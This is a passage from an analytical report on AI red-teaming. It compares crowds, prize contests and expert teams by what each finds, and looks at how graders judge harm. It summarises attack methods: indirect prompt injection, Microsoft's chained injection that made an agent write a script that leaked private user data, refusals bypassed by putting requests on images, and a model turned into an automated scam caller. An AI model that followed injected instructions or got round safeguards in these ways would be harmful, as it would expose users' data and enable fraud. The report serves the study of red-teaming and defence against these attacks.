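To keep people interested, the judges introduced two levels of reward during the first day. A participant could earn $50 for an interesting single example or $500 for evidence of a general failure. The smaller reward attracted a large number of attacks that participants could mass-produce against the model's safeguards. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for such attacks. Attenberg and colleagues had the same problem with their flat bonus in 2011.

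McGregor and colleagues still recommend some reward for small findings. They describe a security engineer who began by submitting single examples and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The $50 payments kept him going, and after several conversations with the judges he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the money paid out, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He produced different kinds of finding on the same model as the judges changed what they would pay for and explained what they wanted. This is only one case, and he was also gaining practice, but it suggests that some of what looks like a limit on a tester's ability comes from how an organiser judges the work.

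Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had a similar experience. Writing for CSET, he says he first tried to get forbidden information out of the model, as he would with any new system. After talking to an organiser, he turned to the claims in the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so he asked the model to explain laws that do not exist, and it made up their contents. He submitted eight examples, then wrote 12 more when the judges asked for 20.

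Shea-Blymyer's report won the prize for the best single submission, and the Allen Institute added a warning about professional advice to the model card. Players in 2023 had also found that chatbots invent laws, but his report was more useful to a developer because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses and that its documentation omitted this. He concluded, however, that testing legal advice properly would require a panel of lawyers.

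The 2024 DEF CON event also partly tested Feffer and colleagues' expectation that a crowd with plenty of time and an open brief would explore more widely. Participants this time had two days, little direction at the start and a model card that described OLMo as suitable for all common uses. A harmless failure, such as a bad summary, would have counted if it contradicted the card. In most submissions, participants still tried to get past the safeguards and produce something harmful.

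McGregor and colleagues attribute this to DEF CON attracting people who enjoy defeating controls. The $50 rewards probably contributed, and the filter was set more permissively than the judges had expected, which made such attacks easier. Two days is also far less than the months some expert teams get. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a longer session and open-ended instructions are enough to get testers to look for a wider range of problems.

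On the second day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had difficulty with languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule made grading more reliable but excluded failures that appeared only in other languages. Overall, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* described the emphasis on process and rigour as a step in the right direction.

### Crowds chosen for their languages and cultures

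In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise focused on languages other than English. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries took part, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models, in both English and regional languages.

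This crowd consisted of two groups. The in-person event on 5 November involved specialists in culture, languages and AI, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* states that the online part had more than 300 participants from seven countries. Calling all the participants a public crowd would credit ordinary users with some of the experts' work.

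Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* describes many racially and culturally offensive answers that participants found in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. A tester who speaks only English could not have found the failures in Malay, but a Malay speaker may have produced them quite easily, since the exercise concentrated on everyday use. How easy a failure is to find therefore depends on who is testing.

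*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) uses this exercise to argue for public red-teaming on a national or regional scale. Such a programme can draw on people who know the norms of the places where companies will deploy a system, and help smaller firms that have no testers of their own. The partners also used the results to build new tests.

Organisers can give similar participants very different tasks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks. IMDA chose to change the subject from stereotypes to leaks, so comparing the two sets of findings would reveal little about what Asian testers care about.

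*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) analysed a university competition in which participants wrote prompts to produce biased output from generative AI tools. The researchers found reproducible biases in eight categories and sorted the strategies that participants had used. Non-expert users can evidently find bias that other people can reproduce. The same caution applies here, though, because the competition required participants to look for bias, so the study cannot show whether they would have chosen it over privacy or bad medical advice.

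### Competitors who enter for prizes

Prize contests attract the third kind of crowd. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, has run public contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the community around the platform grew to about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its online chat channel. Anyone can enter, so the contests can attract people whom an organiser recruiting by job title would probably miss. The most successful competitor on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

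These competitors have more time than visitors at a convention. A contest that Gray Swan held with the UK government's AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reports that competitors made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, succeeded 62,000 times and won $171,800 in prizes. Its published payouts show that at least five of the ten leading competitors won more than $5,000 each. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that it had paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total.

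Time limits affect whether testers find the kind of failure these contests reward. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that some models in the first contest failed within minutes, while those from companies that had invested more in safeguards took many hours to break. Clever competitors could usually defeat even those within about a day. A tester with a single 50-minute slot would have had little chance against the stronger models.

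The success rate in the 2025 contest was 3.4% of all attempts. The 42% rate at DEF CON in 2023 was a share of only the attempts that competitors thought had worked, so the two rates are not comparable.

The contest's 62,000 successes also covered a limited range of risks. The organisers named 44 harmful behaviours by AI agents, systems that take actions for a user as well as answering questions, and released them in four waves. On average, each behaviour accounted for about 1,400 successes. So many repeated failures give a developer a detailed picture of the listed risks, but competitors had no reason to spend a month looking for unlisted behaviours that would win them nothing. The crowdworkers' results were narrow for a different reason, since these competitors had time, skill and a reason to succeed.

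Sponsors therefore strongly influence what contests find. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's largest contest, which opened on 20 October 2026 with new scenarios due each week until 2 November. It covers only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. This is a serious security problem for companies that sell agents, and those companies chose it as a priority.

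Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* makes a related complaint about an OpenAI challenge, arguing that hypothetical worst cases should not overshadow existing harms. If AI firms do favour the risks their own circles worry about, recruiting testers from the public will not correct this when the same firms decide what earns a prize.

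Contests have a clearer advantage in the strength of their attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers them valuable because they let evaluators study what dedicated adversaries can find, especially when a model already resists well-known attacks. But Fredrikson said that testing agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

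The best competitors can also move into paid work. Gray Swan invites top performers to join real testing projects. It also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. If the lawyer from Melbourne took this route, he would have the access and status of an outside expert, although he had entered as a member of the crowd.

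## What expert teams found and how they were chosen

The claim that experts favour the risks their own circles already worry about began with OpenAI, which had organised such testing itself. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that its way of finding outside testers probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Feffer and colleagues took up the point in their survey the following year. OpenAI knew how it had recruited people and had little to gain from pointing out a weakness, so its statement carries some weight. But it was describing a likely effect, and it did not report comparing the testers' findings with those of a second team recruited in a different way.

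### How OpenAI chose its testers for GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50. They came mainly from 13 fields: fairness, AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), trust and safety in industry, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI said it chose these fields mainly because earlier AI systems had shown problems in some of them and users were becoming interested in applying language models to others.

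Within each field, OpenAI looked for people with previous research or industry experience. It acknowledged that this favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry, and that participants typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It wrote that the selection "introduces some biases" and had probably affected how testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values.

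OpenAI defined expertise more broadly, to include "lived experiences" as well as knowledge of a field. A woman whose former partner has tracked her online could therefore count as an expert on privacy. But a recruiter who looks for research papers and job titles will seldom find her unless she also works on privacy.

The experts' findings were more detailed than most of what crowds produced. Testers in the weapons area put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. However, its answers were often too vague to use, particularly when testers asked for multi-step instructions, and its mistakes tended to look convincing. Testers could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor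 at writing programs to exploit them.

A tester has to know which answers are right to report any of this. When crowdworkers asked about bombs, Anthropic's researchers were not sure they could tell whether the answers were correct. Experts can also report that a system fails to provide something dangerous, which is useful to a developer and hard for a layperson to establish.

Besides risks from weapons and hacking, the team found stereotypes and other social biases, and some versions of the model gave evasive answers when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Although fairness was on the list of fields, OpenAI concentrated on how the model depicted groups of people and gave less attention to what might happen if someone used it to decide who gets a job or a loan.

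A chemist may have years of training that help in judging a model's answers but almost no practice in using the model. OpenAI found that its domain experts struggled to get useful results from the base model, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It therefore gave them versions that followed instructions, including some with unfinished safeguards. Microsoft's in-house specialists, by contrast, explored raw GPT-4 in their first round of work on Bing Chat.

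### What the DALL·E 2 exercise adds

In February 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, OpenAI asked 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it, according to a press article archived by the AI Incident Database. It later engaged more than twice as many people for GPT-4.

The same article reports that OpenAI tried to filter out a kind of image that was harmful to women and found that the system then produced fewer images of women in general. This problem is easy to overlook when testing one picture at a time, because a single picture without a woman in it is not a failure. To find it, someone has to think of absence as a possible harm and then compare large numbers of pictures. A team also has to test again after each fix, because the fix may have caused a new problem.

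The right mix of experts changes as the product does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says outside testers are particularly valuable when a system gains new abilities, such as inpainting (editing part of an existing picture), which DALL·E acquired in 2022. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image generator that can also search the web and make several pictures from one request. A security specialist would probably think of planting misleading text on a web page that the generator will read, but a researcher who knows how pictures stereotype people might not.

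### How the choice of fields shapes the findings

The choice of experts can limit which risks are tested. A developer starts with a guess about where the risks are, looks for people who know those areas and gives them access to the system. They find failures in the areas they know, and those failures influence what the developer tests next. A risk outside the original guess can therefore go untested even when everyone involved is careful and honest.

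OpenAI documented some of these steps for GPT-4. Others are inferences that fit its account.

| Step | What OpenAI reported | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risk areas | It began with a hypothesis about the highest risks and adjusted it as testing went on | That people outside AI and academia would have chosen different areas |
| Recruiting | It approached people with research or experience in those areas | That it found them through personal networks |
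| Giving access | Testers used early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards | That some fields received many more hours than others |
| Finding failures | Testers reported problems in the areas they examined | That areas without testers had equally serious problems |
| Deciding what to do next | The first findings led to more research and further testing in key areas | That risks missing from the first round stayed missing |

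The experts' shared ties to three countries fit the claim that OpenAI's staff recruited people they knew, but a search through research published in English could have produced much the same list. An open call for applicants might help if the problem was personal contacts, but it would not fix a reliance on research published in English if applicants still needed publications.

The team was also small for the number of fields it covered. If OpenAI had divided 50 people evenly among 13 fields, each field would have had about four. The findings on nuclear risk, for example, would then have depended on what four people thought to try. In describing its recruitment, OpenAI listed the fields but not how many people or hours each received, so the real split could have been much less even.

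The last row of the table matters most for later work. Alongside the expert exercise, OpenAI built automated tests for categories it had identified as high risk, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. These tests let a developer check each new version quickly, but they can only measure harms that someone has already named. If the first team overlooks a risk, it may go untested for years while the results for other risks look reassuring.

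None of this proves that the selection was biased, because a company that picked exactly the right fields would also recruit specialists in them and find failures there. Better evidence of bias would be a serious failure, discovered after release, that the team missed but someone outside the usual circles could have predicted.

Even outside experts with no conflict of interest may share the outlook of the people who invited them and worry about the same things. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* describes external red-teaming as work by outside stakeholders in collaboration with the company. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* argues that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is plausible, since a university biologist has less reason than an employee to protect a launch date.

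### What clinicians can see in a medical answer

Medicine is a good place to look for failures that lay testers would miss, because a dangerous answer can read just like a sound one. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites studies in which small changes of wording, missing context or slight contradictions altered a model's diagnosis or recommended treatment. A doctor can write a case in which the patient mentions a pregnancy in passing, then check whether the model changes the drug. A layperson could write the same case but might not know that the drug should change.

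The paper cites earlier work in which teams supervised by clinicians found safety errors that standard testing had missed. It also criticizes most medical red-teaming for covering isolated fields or relying on small sets of attacks. The earlier work compared clinician-supervised teams only with standard tests. Its results make it likely that lay testers would miss the same errors, but nobody gave lay testers the same model and the same amount of time to check.

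*SafeMed-R1* (2026) gives a better idea of how much expert labour this takes. Its developers built a medical language model and wrote about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese. Some asked for diagnoses or prescriptions that the model was not authorised to give, and others asked for treatments that violate medical guidelines. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed question-and-answer pairs for the project, checking whether each was relevant, correct and sufficient.

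The physicians therefore served mainly as graders. Of the 160, 90% were residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, and 10% were chief medical officers. Nearly half of all the physicians were in their first or second year of residency. The total alone doesn't show these differences in experience, which matter if someone who has been a resident for six months has to grade an answer with a subtle cardiology mistake.

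When the model failed an item five times, as it did with 6.4% of items, the item went to a second-stage panel, where at least two licensed clinicians assessed it independently. If the experts could not agree, the developers removed or rewrote the item. This is a sensible way to get rid of badly worded questions, but it may also get rid of cases on which competent doctors disagree. A chatbot that answers such a case with complete confidence could badly mislead a patient.

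A team recruited through hospitals instead of AI companies has different knowledge, but it may still come from the same countries. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) grew out of a workshop, and its authors work mostly at universities and hospitals in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, the three countries that OpenAI gave as examples. An author list is only a rough guide to who did the testing, but a team like this might know a lot about prescribing and very little about how patients in Lagos or Manila describe their symptoms.

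### Financial failures that look harmless

In finance, the rules often determine what counts as a failure. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, looked at investment management and capital markets in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025).

A bank's chatbot might mention, in a polite and accurate summary, that one client is about to buy another company. Nothing in that sentence is offensive, but if the purchase is not yet public and could move the share price, sharing the news with the wrong person may lead to insider trading. Banks that arrange deals often hold such information about several companies at once. Similarly, an investment firm can break advertising rules with a statement that is true but leaves out something important.

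General safety standards can even be wrong for a particular industry. Gehrmann and colleagues discuss a benchmark from MLCommons, a group that publishes shared tests for AI systems, which accepts financial advice from a chatbot as long as it comes with a disclaimer. That may be reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, but a disclaimer may not be enough for a firm with a legal duty to act in its client's best interest.

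The researchers wrote their own list of risks for the industry, collected examples through red-teaming and used these to test several openly available guardrails, which are separate programs that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The guardrails missed most of the risks on the list.

This result is more about how attempts are graded than how they are made. If an organiser had used one of these guardrails to decide which attempts succeeded, the exercise would have recorded few financial failures, whoever made the attempts. A lay tester might well have produced some of the same replies by accident and moved on, thinking the chatbot had behaved well. Gehrmann and colleagues compared filters with a specialist's list of risks, so their study cannot show how often that would happen.

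They organised their list around firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades and vendors, such as Bloomberg, that supply technology to both. To keep the subject manageable, they left out consumer finance, including credit scoring. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but someone wrongly refused a loan would be unlikely to find her problem on the list. Specialists can narrow the search for risks within their profession, just as AI companies can narrow it across professions.

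In the same paper, Gehrmann and colleagues give some evidence of what academics worry about. They cite an earlier review which found that almost two thirds of safety analyses of general chatbots focus on misinformation, unfair depictions of groups and toxic language. Anthropic's crowdworkers also spent much of their time on prejudice and offensive language. Crowds and academics may therefore overlap more in what they look for than the usual contrast suggests, and both may tend to overlook financial rules and other specialist harms.

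### Microsoft's security specialists

Company teams can get their priorities from the department they grew out of. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from existing security work. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security. It later looked increasingly for harmful content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, in categories it defined with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The products had also changed, so the team's background only partly explains its early focus.

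The team begins each operation by asking what damage a system could do, then works backwards to possible attacks. It considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read a coded message does not need testing with attacks written in that code. The same language model can be fairly safe when it helps someone write fiction and much riskier when it summarises patients' records. Starting from damage makes testers less likely to just repeat their favourite attacks, though they still have to imagine the damage.

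Some of the team's attacks would be very hard to carry out in a short task. In one operation, testers wrote instructions in a language for which the model had little training data, and used them to discover the names of internal functions. They then hid more instructions in material the system would read, which made it write a script using those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. Each step depended on the one before, and a visitor with 50 minutes might have completed only the first, which would not have looked like a serious failure.

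Other attacks were simple. One model that could interpret pictures usually refused illegal requests when testers typed them, but often complied when they put the same words on an image, which anyone with basic editing software could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. So expert teams also look for failures that are easy to produce, and their advantage may be that they know which of these would matter.

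The team also explored a harm that existing tests did not measure. Testers got a language model to accept a scammer's goal, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to create an automated system that could try to talk a person into a scam. This is some evidence that experts look beyond standard lists of harms, although OpenAI had already raised persuasive text as a concern about GPT-4. The scam was one of five case studies that Microsoft's own staff selected from more than 80 operations, so the published examples may not be typical.

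### Who writes the attacks that others reuse

Many developers test their models with datasets of attacks written by other people, so the choice of writers can affect far more than one exercise. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues identified 107 such datasets and code repositories while looking for people to interview for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. Universities alone produced 39, universities and companies together produced 34, companies alone produced 19, and open-source communities produced 15. Universities therefore helped produce about two thirds of them.

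All 22 people who agreed to an interview had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although some had on other projects. One interviewee said a machine could not reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that professionals would have to check them.

Interviewees' personal judgement shaped the datasets in small ways. One included mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another's team compiled prompts about social stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Such choices are hard to avoid, but they spread when others reuse the data. Ten of the 22 interviewees had built their research on existing datasets, often adopting their definitions of harm.

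The interviews support the idea of a narrow circle, but the researchers' search method limits that support. They searched websites where programmers share datasets and code, ranked the results by downloads, citations and similar measures, and worked down the list. A toxicologist who tests chatbots for a hospital would have little reason to post anything on those sites. The researchers also left out work on images, computer code and security exploits. They invited 76 people, and only three of the 16 who worked in industry accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60. The study is informative about people who make well-known public datasets, but much less so about the confidential expert teams inside companies.

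### What employers let testers look for

Even a well-chosen expert can test only what the organiser allows. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One was the risk manager who compared the work to content moderation. A government project had invited him as an outside expert to test its chatbot, and he received a list of between 4,000 and 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. His task, which used little of his broad knowledge of crises, was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

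Timing and pressure from managers also limited what testers could achieve. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes. A tester working for an outside contractor recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another team found a way into the systems behind a weather service, and angry managers ordered it to stop. A low number of failures in the final report from a project like these may have very little to do with the testers' backgrounds.

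Several employers were satisfied with avoiding trouble. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the worst in its industry on AI safety but was content to be second worst, since regulators would probably punish somebody else. Testers at such a company look for no risks beyond those the regulator prioritizes.

The interviews also include a case in which experts were poor substitutes for users. A company developing a therapy chatbot asked psychologists for help, and they contributed standard questionnaires for assessing patients. The questionnaires were sound, but people often found them confusing or annoying when they came from a chatbot, and the company had to shorten them. The psychologists knew how patients respond to a therapist, but users responded differently to a chatbot.

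The researchers found their first participants on social and professional platforms and asked them to suggest others, which tends to bring in people who know one another. The average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience in red-teaming, and only two were women. Some of the counts in the paper cover 15 people instead of 17. The researchers could not watch the participants work or check their accounts with managers, and lists of forbidden terms may be more common in China than elsewhere. The accounts still show that selecting experts is only one of several ways an organisation can narrow what they find.

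### Whether experts are right to favour rare harms

Rare and severe harms arguably deserve more testing hours per finding, because one reliable set of instructions for a weapon could contribute to many deaths, while a hundredth insult teaches the developer almost nothing. Counting findings would therefore undervalue an expert who spends a week on one possible route to a weapon and finds a single failure, compared with a crowd that produces hundreds of insults.

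At the search model's assumed rates, any tester finds about 6 failures an hour in the easy area. In the hard area, an expert who has finished preparing finds 0.3 an hour and a lay tester finds 0.02. An expert's hour is therefore better spent in the hard area if a failure there is expected to do more than 20 times as much harm as one in the easy area. For a lay tester, the harm must be more than 300 times as great.

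Suppose the true figure is 100, and count an easy failure as one unit of harm. In the hard area, the expert finds 30 units an hour and the lay tester finds 2. In the easy area, each finds 6. The expert should then work on the hard area and the lay tester on the easy one, so a difference in their findings could mean that the organiser has divided the work sensibly.

TheNUMBER 100 is hard to justify. If the true figure is 10, the expert uncovers only 3 units an hour in the hard area and would do more good looking for everyday failures. The developer's staff and the experts they invite usually choose the figure, and theirs are the priorities in question. An expert on biological weapons who has spent a career thinking about how bad an attack would be is well placed to judge the damage, but she may be less good at comparing it with the damage from a million slightly wrong answers about benefits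 or rent.

Expected harm also depends on how likely anyone is to exploit the failure. The weapons testers on GPT-4 used an objective measure, the hours it saved compared with search engines. But OpenAI stated that the testing was not meant to estimate how likely a person was to use the model to build such weapons. Without that estimate, the exercise can't show whether the right figure is nearer 10 or 100.

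Outside standards can help in some fields. Financial regulators had decided that leaks of confidential deal information were serious long before chatbots existed, so Gehrmann and colleagues did not have to rely on the AI industry's opinion of how serious they were. But the Chinese keyword lists also came from outside the companies, and they narrowed the search.

The objection about circular judgement is also limited, because experts who rate their own subject as important may still be right. A developer would be wrong to ignore nuclear specialists just because they worry about nuclear weapons. The objection is stronger for harms that nobody on the team was asked to rate. OpenAI's experts came from 13 fields and could disagree about whether bias or biological risk deserved more attention, but a risk outside those fields would have received no rating.

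## Comparing pools: what they attack and what they recognise as harm

Each organiser sorted its results differently, so it is hard to tell from the separate accounts whether their testers attacked different things. Weidinger and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem in STAR, the Google DeepMind study that paid testers for their time. They placed the dialogues from their own January 2024 exercise on one map with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, those of the 2023 DEF CON players and a set of conversations in which ordinary users had reported a problem.

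### How STAR directed its testers

STAR's 225 testers, all US residents, held 8,360 dialogues averaging 16.4 turns with a proprietary chatbot. They spent 1,614 hours in total, or nearly 12 minutes per dialogue, about twice as long as Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers or the DEF CON players took.

Every tester worked from parameterised instructions that specified up to five things: the rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, what kind of user to imitate, a topic and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group of people to target. A program set all of these except the topic, which the tester chose. For example, a tester might have to pose as someone who wants entertainment and use only gentle pressure to draw out a stereotype about Asian women.

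Because the program drew the values at random, the attacks spread fairly evenly over the combinations of race and gender that the researchers had picked, with gaps where they could not recruit enough people, such as Asian men and non-binary people. The chatbot was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but some combinations of the two made a difference. It produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men, although exploratory tests found this only for some groups of non-white women. An open brief could easily have hidden this pattern, because few people with a free choice would have tried similar attacks against one combination after another.

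### Four sets of dialogues on one map

To build the map, Weidinger and colleagues took a random sample of up to 4,000 dialogues from each source. Software converted each dialogue into a list of numbers, so that dialogues with similar content had similar lists, and a second program reduced these lists to positions on a flat surface. An algorithm then grouped neighbouring dialogues into 20 clusters. Two reviewers named the clusters independently, and a third helped settle the two names they disagreed on.

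The table gives the three largest clusters in each exercise and the two largest among the dialogues users flagged. The percentages come from the counts Weidinger and colleagues published.

| Subject of the dialogues | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Creative writing and explicit sexual content | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
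| Crime and malicious use | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Gender and race bias concerning women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
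| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

No cluster is among the three largest in more than one exercise. The organisers' choices, rather than differences between the testers, explain a good deal of this. STAR's testers followed template instructions to target race and gender. At DEF CON, 359 of the 437 dialogues in a cluster on mathematics came from a challenge to make the chatbot get a sum wrong.

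Weidinger and colleagues describe the DEF CON instructions as more open-ended than their own and observe that players nevertheless concentrated on narrow failures, such as leaks of personal data. I doubt this tells us much about what players do when left alone. In the DEF CON challenge with the most conversations, the task was to obtain a hidden credit card number, so the players who went after financial data were attempting a challenge they had been offered.

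Anthropic's crowdworkers had the freest choice of the three groups, and on the map their attacks mainly involved malicious acts, explicit stories and crime. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label attacks from the same collection, discrimination and hate speech were the most common labels, whereas the map's three clusters about bias, racism and hatred of particular groups make up only 15% of Anthropic's sample. The reviewers could give an attack two labels and read only attacks on two versions of the chatbot. The map places each dialogue in a single cluster based on its whole text, including the chatbot's replies. If a worker asked for a story that insults immigrants, a reviewer might have labelled it hate speech while the software grouped it with fiction. The harms a crowd appears to prefer therefore depend partly on how its attacks are classified.

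STAR's structured instructions did not make its exercise broader overall. Its three largest clusters hold 56% of its sample, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON, where the menu covered many unrelated subjects. The counts do support a more modest claim by Weidinger and colleagues, that a template lets the organiser decide where the attacks will go and that organisers who give up this control by using an open brief do not get wider coverage in return.

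### What users complained about

All three exercises largely missed the subjects that users flagged. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the users' sample and about 1% or less of each exercise. Users supplied 426 of the 438 dialogues about software and image analysis, and 168 of the 170 in a cluster where the chatbot dodged the request or said it could not answer. Together, these three clusters account for 49% of what users flagged and less than 1% of what testers tried.

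Differences in scope explain some of this gap. Users flagged any behaviour they found undesirable, which could include a chatbot failing to fix a programmer's bug, but red-teaming does not usually look for that kind of problem. Testers in STAR could not upload files, so they could not test how the chatbot responded to photographs. Anthropic had asked its workers to elicit offensive and harmful things, so they had little reason to try everyday requests such as restaurant recommendations.

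Still, bad advice can do real damage, and the largest cluster was probably not all trivial. Weidinger and colleagues take the lack of overlap as a sign that red-teaming needs to cover more of the failures that occur in real use.

The users' sample also misses some real failures, because people can flag only what they notice. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong dose has no reason to complain, so users are likely to flag least often the failures that a domain expert would catch. Medical subjects made up 4% of the users' sample, the same as for Anthropic and DEF CON, but that figure does not measure the share of real harm that is medical.

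The map cannot isolate the effect of the testers, because the samples also differed in other ways. The three exercises spanned more than two years and used different chatbots, and the users' complaints date from 2023 and concern a proprietary chatbot. The chatbots also wrote in different styles, which Weidinger and colleagues warn may have affected where dialogues appear on the map. A chatbot that often refuses will produce many similar dialogues, whatever people ask it.

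A more basic gap is that none of the three exercises used a handpicked team of domain experts as testers. STAR employed medical professionals and fact-checkers, but as graders. The map therefore compares three groups of mostly non-specialist testers, and nobody knows where OpenAI's chemists or Anthropic's biosecurity team would have appeared on it.

### Graders from the group under attack

STAR offers better evidence about grading, because the researchers deliberately varied who did it. Two graders read each dialogue, rated on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. When an attack had targeted a group of people, the graders normally belonged to that group, but Weidinger and colleagues also had outsiders grade some of these dialogues for comparison.

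The paper gives three different figures for how often graders from outside the targeted group saw a violation: 39% of cases in a table, 30% in the text and 38% in an appendix. The table gives 45% for graders from the targeted group. Even the 39% looks wrong, because the same table shows outsiders seeing a violation in 41% of hate speech cases and 41% of stereotype cases, which should combine to about 41%. If that is the true figure, the gap between the two groups is about four percentage points, not the 15 implied by the text.

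The figures for the separate rules are steadier. For hate speech, graders from the targeted group saw a violation in 50% of cases and other graders in 41%, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups graded only 17% of the dialogues, so most of the comparison is between people who read different conversations.

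The written reasons show that members of the targeted group differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. Members more often objected when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the user said something bigoted and the chatbot let it pass, and they gave more credit for disclaimers and refusals. A team drawn from only one of these groups would have missed some of the harms the other noticed.

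The higher rate of violations does not in itself show that members of the targeted group graded more accurately, and no independent list of correct verdicts exists to check either set of graders against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people have relevant expertise about insults to their own group and that their judgement has a better claim to legitimacy. Their argument is persuasive if the question is whether a reply would demean the people it describes.

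Testers' identity mattered less, at least for the success rate. STAR planned for half of the attacks on a group to come from its members and half from outsiders. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of their attacks, and outsiders in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% of their attacks, and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

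This is one of the few comparisons in which two kinds of tester attacked the same chatbot with the same kind of brief, but its success rates may not capture every difference between them. The template specified which group everyone should target, so any advantage members have in thinking of neglected subjects could not appear. Members might also have found subtler or more realistic failures at the same rate, which the published rates would not show because they count all successes equally.

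### How often graders agree

Differences between groups of graders are small next to the differences among individuals. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Anthropic's study, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the original worker had used. Kappa among these four people was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as a success. If half of all attacks succeed, two people guessing would agree half the time, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agree on about three attacks in four.

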